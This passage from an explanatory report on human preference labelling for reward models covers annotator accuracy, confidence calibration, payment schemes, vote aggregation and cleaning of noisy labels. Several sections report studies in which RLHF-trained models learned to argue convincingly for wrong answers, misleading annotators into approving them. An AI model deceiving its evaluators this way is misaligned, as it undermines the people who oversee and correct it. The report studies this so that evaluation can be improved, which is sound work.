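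People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones, and on the deception questions it separated the two no better than chance. People noticed some everyday signs of fraud or manipulation that the AI missed, but the system had no way to identify which questions to send to them.

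The researchers also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with reasons, for questions on which it had little confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own 37.7%. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People often chose the first suggestion even when the second was right.

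Another approach was to split each question into smaller ones and ask people only about the parts on which the AI was unsure. This helped with some questions about long texts and searchable facts. It did not help people detect deception, because the AI's smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never whether the other AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Anyone who divides a judgement into parts needs to check that the parts still include the question they want answered.

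### Access to the source

Seeing the source can lower the false positive rate even without an AI checker. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were plausible false answers that the researchers had asked an AI to write, such as Alberta for a study that took place in Scotland. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation.

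The study reports how often people accepted an answer and how often they were right. With 30% of the answers wrong, these two figures imply the false positive rate:

f = 1/2 + (acceptance − accuracy) / (2 × 0.30)

For the group with the full article, acceptance was 71.5% and accuracy 85.7%, which gives about 26%.

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | False positive rate | Right answers accepted | Seconds per correct judgement |
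|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | About 26% | About 91% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | About 19% | About 84% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | About 60% | About 98% | 25 |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a project that tracked only accuracy might have chosen the AI explanation because it was fastest. Yet people who saw it approved three times as many wrong answers as those who saw the paragraphs. They also accepted almost every right answer, which offset most of the loss in accuracy. If wrong answers had been more common, their accuracy would have been much lower.

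This explanation was unusually misleading. Irons and colleagues told people that a different AI would check the answer, but they had instructed the AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. It still sometimes pointed out that a wrong answer was wrong. The 60% therefore measures the effect of one-sided arguments, not of an honest AI checker. It is similar to the rates in Wen's reading experiment after RLHF, where the model also argued for its own answer.

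Excerpts also have a drawback. People who saw only three paragraphs rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm them. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with the AI explanation. A sensible labelling form would show the relevant passages first and link to the whole document.

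### Expertise, time and pay

Recruiting self-described experts may not make labels more accurate. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowd workers 69.0%. Local students with training in the subject reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. The paper suggests that the crowd workers hadn't understood that "expertise" meant linguistics. The students may also have been more attentive, so the 12-point gap can't be attributed to expertise alone.

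Untrained annotators can also be consistently too generous. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy in written conversations. Empathy has no answer key, so the experts' ratings are a standard that hasn't been proven correct, but the result suggests that untrained annotators would approve replies that experts find lacking.

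In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, even experienced programmers missed bugs. A project should therefore test candidates on wrong answers from its own field before paying them expert rates.

More time should help, but the evidence is indirect. A passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read, but Wen's annotators had three minutes. People with no time limit set the QuALITY gold labels, so the questions were answerable. However, those people did not see a persuasive argument for a wrong answer, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. In the Irons study, the slowest group caught more errors than the fastest, but the two groups also saw different information.

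Paying annotators for accuracy slowed them down and did not clearly make them more accurate. Jain and colleagues offered some annotators a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their judgements right. Without AI help, accuracy on the unsure cases was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus seemed to help on the sentences that the AI had got wrong, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, but annotators still over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, a payment for the best performers did not improve accuracy either.

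A project can test whether more time is worth the money by giving randomly chosen annotators a longer time limit on the same answers, with the source available to everyone. It needs about 160 independent judgements of wrong answers under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 45% to 30%. The test should also include right answers, because annotators with more time may become more suspicious and reject those too.

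## What annotators' confidence and explanations are worth

Approving a wrong answer does less damage if the annotator marks the approval as doubtful, because someone else can then check it. Some teams therefore use the labelling form to ask annotators how sure they are, and some also ask for a written reason. Both questions take paid time, and the replies can mislead a team that accepts them without checking.

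### Confidence, strength and agreement

Annotators can report on a form how sure they are, how much better they think one answer is, or how many other people they think would make the same choice. The three replies are often correlated, but versions of the egg pair show how one can be high while another is low.

| The two answers | How much better one is | How sure the annotator is | Others who would agree |
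|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, except that one misspells "fridge" | Slightly | Almost certain | Nearly everyone |
| One gives a week and the other three weeks, and she has looked it up | Much | Almost certain | Perhaps half, if they don't look it up |
| The same two, but she hasn't looked it up | Much, whichever is right | Barely more than a guess | Perhaps half |
| Both correct, one short and one chatty, and she dislikes chat | Much | Certain of her own taste | About half |

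Annotation forms often confuse confidence with the size of the difference between two options. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had annotators choose which of two stories was more like a third and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The guidelines warn that confidence is not the amount of similarity, but they describe 5 as one story being "clearly and distinctly more similar" and 1 as both being equally similar. An annotator who was certain that the two were equally similar would therefore have had to report the lowest confidence. Nobody gave that rating in 200 judgements.

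Agreement among annotators is also a poor measure of how strong a preference is. *ResponseRank* (2025) trains reward models on one annotator's choice and uses the whole group's level of agreement to estimate the strength of that preference. The paper acknowledges that if three of four annotators preferred the answer this one rejected, the data records a strong preference in the wrong direction.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes a similar substitution, because it works out the gap in scores from the share of people who choose each answer. If 98 in 100 reject the misspelt answer, the other one leads by 3.9, which is a huge gap for one typing error. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the formula that divides the gap by a noise term, q, for each prompt:

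P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)/q))

A gap of 1 with q at 0.5 and a gap of 4 with q at 2 both give 88%, so choices alone don't show whether a difference is small and obvious or large and hard to judge. Strength ratings can help to separate the two cases, but Khorasani and colleagues prove that one comparison per prompt is not enough, and most prompts in their data have only one. They therefore estimate the noise from features of the prompt, and acknowledge that the estimate may also include other errors.

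### What strength ratings add

Strength ratings would be useful if people stood by their strong preferences more often than their weak ones. In the three-day repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side again on 34 of 46 pairs (74%) where they had first said "much better", and on 17 of 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. Even a small shift, from "slightly better" to "about the same", also counted as a failure to repeat.

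The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" labels for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 labels that weren't ties. They based this decision on a test with ten people, which is little evidence for discarding more than half of those labels.

Some evidence suggests that strength ratings improve training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded preferences made far fewer errors in which they strongly favoured the wrong answer. Khorasani and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on strength ratings, and a reward model scored its answers above those of a model trained on plain choices in 68% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Their method also corrected for length and noise, so the ratings may account for only part of the improvement. Meta dropped strength ratings when the gains shrank at scale. A rating takes the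 annotator one click, so it is worth collecting even if the developer trains on the binary choice.

### Checking whether confidence is calibrated

Confidence is calibrated if judgements given at 75% are right about 75% of the time. To check this, the project asks annotators to choose an answer on known-answer pairs and then state the chance that their choice is right. The scale runs from 50%, a pure guess, to 100%, since anyone below 50% should have chosen the other answer. The project then groups the judgements by stated confidence and counts how many were right. These figures are made up:

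| Stated confidence | Judgements | Right | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 33 | 55% | 13 points |
| 75% | 180 | 117 | 65% | 7 points |
| 100% | 160 | 136 | 85% | 6 points |
| All (average 81%) | 400 | 286 | 71.5% | 4 points |

These annotators are overconfident by about ten percentage points on average, and they are most overconfident when they say they are certain. Their confidence is still useful, because they are right much more often when they report 100% confidence than when they report 50%. An annotator who reported 71.5% every time and was right that often would be perfectly calibrated, but her confidence couldn't be used to choose which labels to check.

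Annotators' average confidence can be close to their accuracy even if they are overconfident when they feel certain. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their average confidence was 70%. But they called about 35% of their answers a coin toss, and when they claimed to be 100% sure, they were as overconfident as the language models in the same study. A project that relies on annotators' "certain" labels needs to check the accuracy of those labels separately.

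The known-answer pairs also have to be as hard as the ordinary work. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models become more overconfident as questions get harder, and notes that psychologists long ago found the same in people. Confidence falls on harder questions, but by less than accuracy does. Annotators who look well calibrated on easy checks may therefore be badly overconfident about a subtle error in a legal answer.

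Measuring accuracy to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 80 judgements at each step of the confidence scale, or 240 for three steps. An annotator who judges 20 check items a week would need about three months to reach 240, so most projects can check calibration only for groups of annotators.

### Wrong answers approved with full confidence

Wen and colleagues, whose experiment found that RLHF made wrong answers harder to catch, also recorded annotators' confidence. Annotators rated the chance that each answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. On the reading questions, they rated more wrong answers at 100% after RLHF than before. On the programs, most of the additional wrong answers they approved were rated at 75%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the student annotators knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

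If so, confidence would have helped more on the programs than on the reading questions. A project that sent every approval made with less than 100% confidence to a second annotator would have caught many of the newly misleading programs, but would have let through the reading answers that people were sure about.

These results, which Wen and colleagues call preliminary, show confidence only for wrong answers, but calibration also depends on confidence in right ones. If annotators gave 100% confidence to 30 wrong answers and 270 right ones, 90% of the answers they were fully confident in would be right. With only 30 right ones, half would be. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* showed that the reading model was also given too little of each passage to answer most questions. The model's effect on confidence may therefore not carry over to ordinary RLHF.

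When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models only for correct answers, annotators on the reading task chose "not sure" more often for wrong answers, because the arguments were less convincing. Annotators who checked programs became more confident and better calibrated.

### Paying for honest confidence

Annotators' stated confidence also depends on what they earn by stating it. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct judgement at full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% they paid $4 or $2, and "unsure" always earned $2. If p is the chance an annotator gives herself of being right, her expected pay is

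- 9p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 8p at full confidence
- 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p at 75%
- 2 at 50%

Annotators earn the most on average by always claiming to be certain. If p is the chance that an annotator's chosen answer is right, full confidence pays more than answering 75% whenever 1 + 8p is greater than 2 + 2p, or p is above one in six. It pays more than answering "unsure" whenever p is above one in eight. Because she can always pick the answer she finds more likely, p is never below a half. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities.

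Some of the reports of full confidence on the programs may therefore have been sensible bets. An annotator who was 75% sure gave up an average of $3.50 by saying so, which makes the 75% judgements more informative, unless she hadn't worked out the pay scheme. Annotators on the reading task earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they reported, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate. The pay was also the same before and after RLHF, so it doesn't explain why confidence in wrong answers changed.

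A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which people expect to earn the most by stating what they really believe. The best-known one subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the error. If q is the stated chance that the choice is right, a project could pay

- 9 − 8(1 − q)² dollars if the choice is right
- 9 − 8q² dollars if it is wrong

At 100% confidence, this pays $9 for a right answer and $1 for a wrong one, as in Wen's scheme. At 75% it pays $8.50 or $4.50, and at 50% it pays $7 either way. The table shows the expected pay under both schemes.

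| Real chance of being right | Wen: say 100% | Say 75% | Say 50% | Proper rule: say 100% | Say 75% | Say 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | **$5.00** | $3.00 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $6.50 | **$7.00** |
| 75% | **$7.00** | $3.50 | $2.00 | $7.00 | **$7.50** | $7.00 |
| 95% | **$8.60** | $3.90 | $2.00 | **$8.60** | $8.30 | $7.00 |

Under the proper rule, annotators can expect to earn the most by choosing the step closest to their real belief. But someone who answers 50% every time without reading anything still earns $7, which is the behaviour Wen and colleagues were trying to prevent. Changing the amounts doesn't solve this, because as long as nobody can lose money, the rule pays at least three-quarters of the top rate for always answering "unsure". A project can make the rule a small bonus on top of ordinary pay and separately set a minimum accuracy. It also needs to explain the scheme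 with examples, because the rule can't encourage honesty in people who don't understand it. Even then, cautious people may understate their confidence to avoid the $1 payment.

The same squared error can score annotators who are paid by the hour. The project takes the gap between an annotator's stated chance of being right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages over all judgements, so lower is better. The annotators in the calibration table score 0.204. Someone with the same accuracy who said 71.5% every time would also score 0.204, so the annotators' stated figures are no better as probabilities than their overall accuracy. Replacing 50%, 75% and 100% with the observed accuracies of 55%, 65% and 85% lowers the score to 0.191. A project should make this correction before using confidence in any calculation, and test it on new known-answer pairs.

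### What raises confidence without raising accuracy

Several studies have found that people's confidence in judging text depends partly on things that don't make them more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimate how often a language model is right, and that longer explanations make them more confident even when the answers are no more accurate. An annotator may therefore feel surer of the five-sentence egg answer than of "About a week", although both give the same number of days.

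Help from an AI can have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators worked on subjective labelling tasks, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Because the tasks were subjective, the experiment can't show whether the extra confidence was misplaced, but a rise in confidence after annotators start using an AI assistant is no evidence of better labels. The model also scored much better when tested against labels it had influenced.

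In other cases, judgement gets worse and confidence stays the same. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of online comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The comments came from the same collection, but the page attributed them to a person, an AI or both, or gave no source. On a five-point scale, people rated the logic of the flawed comments 3.35 when they believed a person had written them and 2.40 when they saw no source. Their confidence was about the same under every source label. Across the study, it averaged 3.86 out of 5 on flawed comments and 3.90 on sound ones, so it was almost no help in spotting a fallacy. A labelling tool should hide which model wrote each answer, because confidence scores won't show when a model's name has swayed the annotators.

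Confidence was more informative in the story comparisons by Thennal D K and Hatzel. GPT-5, which also judged the stories, gave its highest confidence on 69 of the 100 comparisons. On those, annotators agreed with it 97% of the time when their own confidence was highest, but only about two-thirds of the time when it was low. On the other 31, annotators who felt sure agreed with GPT-5 no more often than chance. Agreeing with a model doesn't make an annotator right, and the numbers are small, but the pattern suggests that confidence mainly separates the easy cases from the rest.

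### Explaining a choice they had not made

A written explanation seems to offer better evidence than a confidence rating, because the annotator has to say what she saw in the answer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with choice blindness, a method from psychology in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and then asks her to explain it.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early preference data. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked for a reason. For four of those ten, the answer shown was the one they had rejected. In 182 of these 200 swapped trials (91%), the person didn't mention in the explanation that anything was wrong.

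In one case, a user asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, but the next page showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

Most of the explanations were less striking. Language models sorted them by content, with some manual checking:

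| What the explanation referred to | Number of 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The rejected answer shown on the page | 42 (21%) | Praise for a list of steps that only this answer contained |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details that the page no longer showed |
| Neither in particular | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

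Participants clearly defended the wrong answer in only about a fifth of the explanations. In more than a third, they described the answer they had actually chosen, perhaps because they wrote from memory without rereading the page. The 91% figure also overstates how unaware people were. Eleven participants reported at least one swap at the time, and nine others described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed a mismatch and blamed a fault in the website.

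The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were wrong or weak. Each person chose with both answers in view, and in an ordinary project that click would already have stored the correct label. The next page hid the comparison and didn't show whether they had picked A or B, so to notice the swap, people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had chosen. Professional tools, by contrast, often keep both answers on screen. Many of the pairs were probably close, since participants matched Anthropic's existing labels only 56% of the time. The sample was small, and all 18 reports came from 11 people, so Wu's range of 86% to 94% understates the uncertainty in the true rate.

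The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence for the label it accompanies. The explanations of unnoticed swaps were about as long as the genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a reviewer couldn't have identified them by length or writing time. The experiment also suggests that annotators might not report a software fault that shows them the wrong choice. Before launch, project staff should label a few pairs with obvious winners and check that the stored data matches what they clicked.

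People can also be wrong about their reasons when nobody has swapped anything. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist. An annotator who favours longer answers may likewise sincerely write that she chose one for its accuracy.

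### What to ask for and how to use it

Confidence is worth collecting when an answer can be right or wrong and the project has enough known-answer pairs to check calibration. Its best use is to decide which labels to review first. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that language models' stated confidence was miscalibrated but still helped to choose which of their answers people should check. The same should hold for annotators whose accuracy rises with their confidence. The review also has to include some labels given at 100% confidence. In the made-up calibration table, 24 of the 114 wrong judgements were given at 100%, and a project that reviewed only less confident labels would miss all 24.

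Matters of taste have no right answer, so asking Maria how sure she is that the short answer about eggs is better will only show how firmly she holds her view. It is more useful to ask her how many of 100 other annotators would choose the same answer, because the project can compare her estimate with their labels. If she expects 90 to agree and only 50 do, she may be mistaking her taste for a rule in the guidelines.

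An annotator can be certain that two answers are equally good, so a confidence scale can't replace the option to mark a tie. The developer can use a tie as evidence that the two answers should get similar scores. To stop annotators from using ties to avoid work, the project can count how often each person marks a tie on known-answer pairs with a clear winner.

Written reasons take the most time, so it makes sense to require them only in the pilot, on disputed pairs, on failed checks and on a small random sample of other labels. Wen and colleagues used them in the training round to help decide whom to drop, including people whose text looked like ChatGPT's. The reasons also helped them see how wrong answers had misled people. A reason is most useful when it points to something a reviewer can check. For example, a reviewer can verify "Answer B says three weeks, but the food-safety page says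 one" in a minute, unlike "B is less accurate". The form should therefore keep both answers visible and ask annotators to mark the sentence that decided their choice.

The wording of the question may also improve the judgement itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* cites research in which people became less overconfident when they considered why they might be wrong or what information they lacked. A form could therefore ask "What would you need to look up to be sure?" before asking for a confidence figure, and let annotators change their choice afterwards. Nobody in these studies tested that question on preference labels. A project could test it by showing it to a random half of its annotators and comparing the two groups' accuracy and calibration on the same known-answer pairs.

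## Combining, filtering and auditing the finished labels

A team that has collected several labels for each pair has to decide what to train the reward model on. Suppose five annotators compare the two correct answers about eggs, and three choose the short one, A.

| Method | What training receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label for A, as if all five had chosen it | Hides the split |
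| Weighting annotators by reliability | A label for A or B, depending on who voted for which | Can mistake an unusual taste for carelessness |
| Keeping every label | Three labels for A and two for B | Keeps careless labels too |
| Predicting the spread of opinion | An average score for each answer and a measure of how much people differ | Needs several labels on many pairs |

### What a majority vote can correct

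If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.896

If five annotators are each right 75% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, single annotators were right 75.1% of the time and each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, but the majority was right only 80.6% of the time. Even three independent annotators should have reached 84%.

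Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring rules, because Jain and colleagues counted a tied vote as "Inaccurate" and a rating of "Can't confidently assess" as wrong.

Uneven difficulty could account for the rest. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on five-eighths of the sentences and guess on the others, for an average of 75%. A majority of five is then right on 99% of the easier sentences and half of the others, or 80.7% overall. Shared mistakes could produce the same result. If all annotators share the same false beliefs about 19% of the sentences and are each right about 93% of the time on the others, single annotators again average 75% and the majority reaches 80.7%.

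Buying more labels would hardly help in either case, since even 25 per sentence would leave the majority at about 81%. When annotators guess, their votes usually split, so the project lead can send the split items to an expert. But when they all believe the same falsehood, they vote unanimously, so an expert has to check some unanimous items as well.

On matters of taste, a vote can only estimate what share of people prefer each answer, and five votes give a poor estimate. If 60% of people prefer A, a panel of five will choose B about a third of the time. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that a contested pair needs between 28 and 97 labels to estimate the share to within ten percentage points, depending on how evenly people are split and how certain the estimate has to be.

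### Giving reliable annotators more weight

If annotators err independently, the best weight for a vote is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the annotator's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. One 90% annotator therefore narrowly outvotes five 60% annotators.

A project can measure p with known-answer pairs or estimate it from the labels themselves. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. The program estimates the right label for each pair, then calculates how often each annotator marks A, B or a tie when the right label is A, when it is B and when it is a tie. It uses those rates to improve its estimates and repeats both steps until the results settle. The rates can reveal habits such as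 marking too many ties.

Huang and colleagues also give a pair less weight in training when reliable annotators disagree about it. Their measure of agreement is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0.03 for a three-to-two split between equally reliable annotators. But the training weight computed from this measure is never below one half, so the split pair still counts at least half as much as the unanimous one. Huang and colleagues report better results than with standard training.

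When annotators' reliability is estimated only from their labels, it largely measures their agreement with each other. If seven in ten annotators like short answers, the three who like friendly detail will look unreliable, and their labels will count for less. The same will happen to the only annotator who looks up how long boiled eggs keep, if the others all wrongly believe three weeks. Huang and colleagues assume that every pair has one true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary rather than an objectively correct answer. This assumption suits factual questions better than matters of taste. It is safer to base annotators' weights on pairs with known answers.

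An annotator's reliability also depends on the subject. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, criticises a common model that uses one number to describe each annotator in all contexts. A nurse may judge medication answers well and Python code badly, so a project needs enough known-answer pairs in each subject to weight each annotator's labels separately by subject.

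### Reward models on disputed pairs

Keeping all five labels on the egg pair trains the reward model on a 60% preference for A. From that pair alone, the Bradley–Terry formula would score A 0.41 higher. With a single majority label, the gap has no such limit and keeps widening until other pairs constrain it or training ends.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each of their two datasets. One model learned to predict the merged HelpSteer2 scores. The average gap between its scores for two answers was 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they disagreed. It was 0.86 even when most annotators called the pair a tie.

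Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models are about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. In this example, the gap between the two responses' rewards was smaller on disputed pairs, but still more than three-quarters as large. Training on every label reduced the gap from 1.57 to 0.68 on agreed pairs and from 0.86 to 0.34 on ties, so the model was hardly better at distinguishing agreed pairs from ties.

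Zhang and colleagues then trained models to predict a range of opinion. One version predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. Another predicts how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5, and counts an answer as divisive if it predicts both 1s and 5s. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a pair that annotators strongly disagreed about as more divisive than a pair they agreed on, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored 46% on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2. The best new models scored 62% and 65%, and were about as good as ordinary ones at picking the preferred answer.

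These models still put the pairs in the wrong order more than a third of the time. A project could use such a model to choose which pairs get extra labels first, but not to decide that a pair is undisputed.

A developer can also use the spread when the finished model chooses between several possible answers. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, replace the average score with

V = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βR))

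where R is one person's score and β sets how heavily low scores count. Suppose everyone gives the short egg answer 6 out of 10, while half give the friendly one 9 and half give it 4. The friendly answer has the higher average, 6.5. With β at 0.1, its value is 6.2 and it still wins. With β at 1, its value falls to 4.7 and the short answer wins.

By choosing β, the developer therefore decides how much to protect people who dislike an answer at the expense of those who love it. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement and fewer very poor results, with similar average quality. Their mathematical guarantee requires several independent human scores for each answer. In practice, they estimate disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small changes, and they acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't directly apply to this estimate.

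### Removing annotators

Some projects drop annotators who seem unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues tested how this affects the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They split annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, repeatedly drew five people for each prompt, and took a majority vote on whether the prompt's harm was above 50 on the 100-point scale. They report that dropping inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts and raised the average rating by over 13 points.

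The paper's appendix suggests smaller effects. Of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, the verdict changed on 17 when only the consistent half voted and on 11 when only the inconsistent half did. The reported 18.6% is 28 prompts, the sum of these two counts, so dropping the inconsistent half would flip only the 17, or about 11%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves. Since the halves are equal in size, removing one moves the overall average by half that difference, or about 6.6 points.

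Those are still large changes, and it isn't clear that they remove error. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. This doesn't test whether someone would rate the same prompt the same way again. An annotator who thinks one privacy prompt is harmless and another dangerous will look inconsistent even if she would give the same ratings next month, while one who rates every privacy prompt 80 will look consistent. Since the inconsistent half was also more permissive, the filter may have removed some people who judge each prompt on its details and find many prompts harmless.

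Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency. This makes the filter less likely to exclude a particular social group, but it could still exclude a view shared by people from different backgrounds. To check, the project lead can show the dropped annotators the prompts whose verdicts flipped after filtering, along with any facts they may lack. If the annotators repeat their ratings and can explain them, the filter is removing a point of view.

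Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. As a milder option, they suggest keeping inconsistent annotators but giving their labels less weight.

Cai and Li did find that filtering helped, but with simulated users. When they dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive, the trained model's win rate against its untrained version rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. Dropping too many users made the trained model worse, because too little data remained. In the simulation, attentive users followed a reward model's choice and careless ones chose at random. None had unusual tastes, so the filter could not remove anyone for having them. Among real people, someone who likes the weaker model's shorter answers could look inattentive.

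### Cleaning the pairs

A project can also keep all its annotators and remove or correct suspicious pairs. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four public datasets. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the original and cleaned data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A reward model not used in the cleaning then scored the trained models' answers. The table shows some of the average scores, which can be compared only within a column.

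| Treatment of suspicious pairs | Anthropic's early data | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove if most of six reward models reject the label | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip the label if most of the six reject it | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Remove only if all six reject the label | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove if GPT-4o rejects the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |

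Removing a pair when most of the committee rejected its label gave the highest score on every dataset, and removal usually worked better than flipping the label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspicious HelpSteer2 pairs and found many poor prompts, including greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any product data. Flipping the label on such a pair doesn't make it useful, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

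Cleaning can also do harm. On HelpSteer2, 8 of the 13 methods lowered the score. A project should therefore train on the original and cleaned data separately before discarding the original.

Yeh and Li had no gold labels to show whether the removed labels were wrong, and the scores in the table come from a reward model. Reward models can share biases, such as the bias toward lists and jargon described earlier, so part of the improvement may only mean that the cleaned data fits those biases better. A better test would be to have people compare answers from the two trained models without knowing which model wrote which.

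Lin and colleagues instead keep the pairs to which a first reward model gives very different scores. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgements matched the existing labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the widest score gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest. Training on the wide-gap pairs improved the results. But their measure ignores which answer scores higher, so it keeps a pair even when the reward model scores the answer labelled worse far above the other. It also discards close pairs like the eggs, from which a developer might learn the most about taste.

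Language models are poor at settling disagreements between annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner about as often on MultiPref pairs where annotators disagreed (73.8%) as on pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed over whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the answer that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Using the judge to settle such disagreements would in effect set a policy on refusals.

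### Training that tolerates wrong labels

Another approach keeps the doubtful labels and changes the training formula to allow for errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison its own weight, w, and sets the chance of the recorded label at

½ + (w − ½) × m

where m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the model being trained agrees with the label. With w at 1, the label counts in full. At ½ it has no influence, and below ½ training treats the other answer as the better one.

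Because the method gives every label its own weight, it could discount any label it didn't fit. To prevent this, it assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from full weight. That assumption suits a few random errors, but it can fail when many annotators share a false belief. If most annotators believe that boiled eggs keep for three weeks, the method may reverse the correct labels of the few who know better.

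Yeh and Li also tested rDPO, an older method that assumes a fixed share of labels were flipped at random. On the original data, it scored below plain DPO on all four datasets, for example 4.24 against 6.00 on Anthropic's. Removing the pairs that most of the committee rejected improved rDPO's scores, but they were still lower than plain DPO's on the original data. The comparison used one base model, and rDPO might do better in other settings, but these results don't support using a formula that tolerates wrong labels as a substitute for checking them.

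### What happens when labels are deliberately flipped

Wu randomly flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on 160,800 training pairs from Anthropic's early data to see how much damage a developer would notice. Wu then trained two kinds of reward model on each version, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were flipped. Wu estimates that it halved with 16% of labels flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher, hardly changed at first. With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

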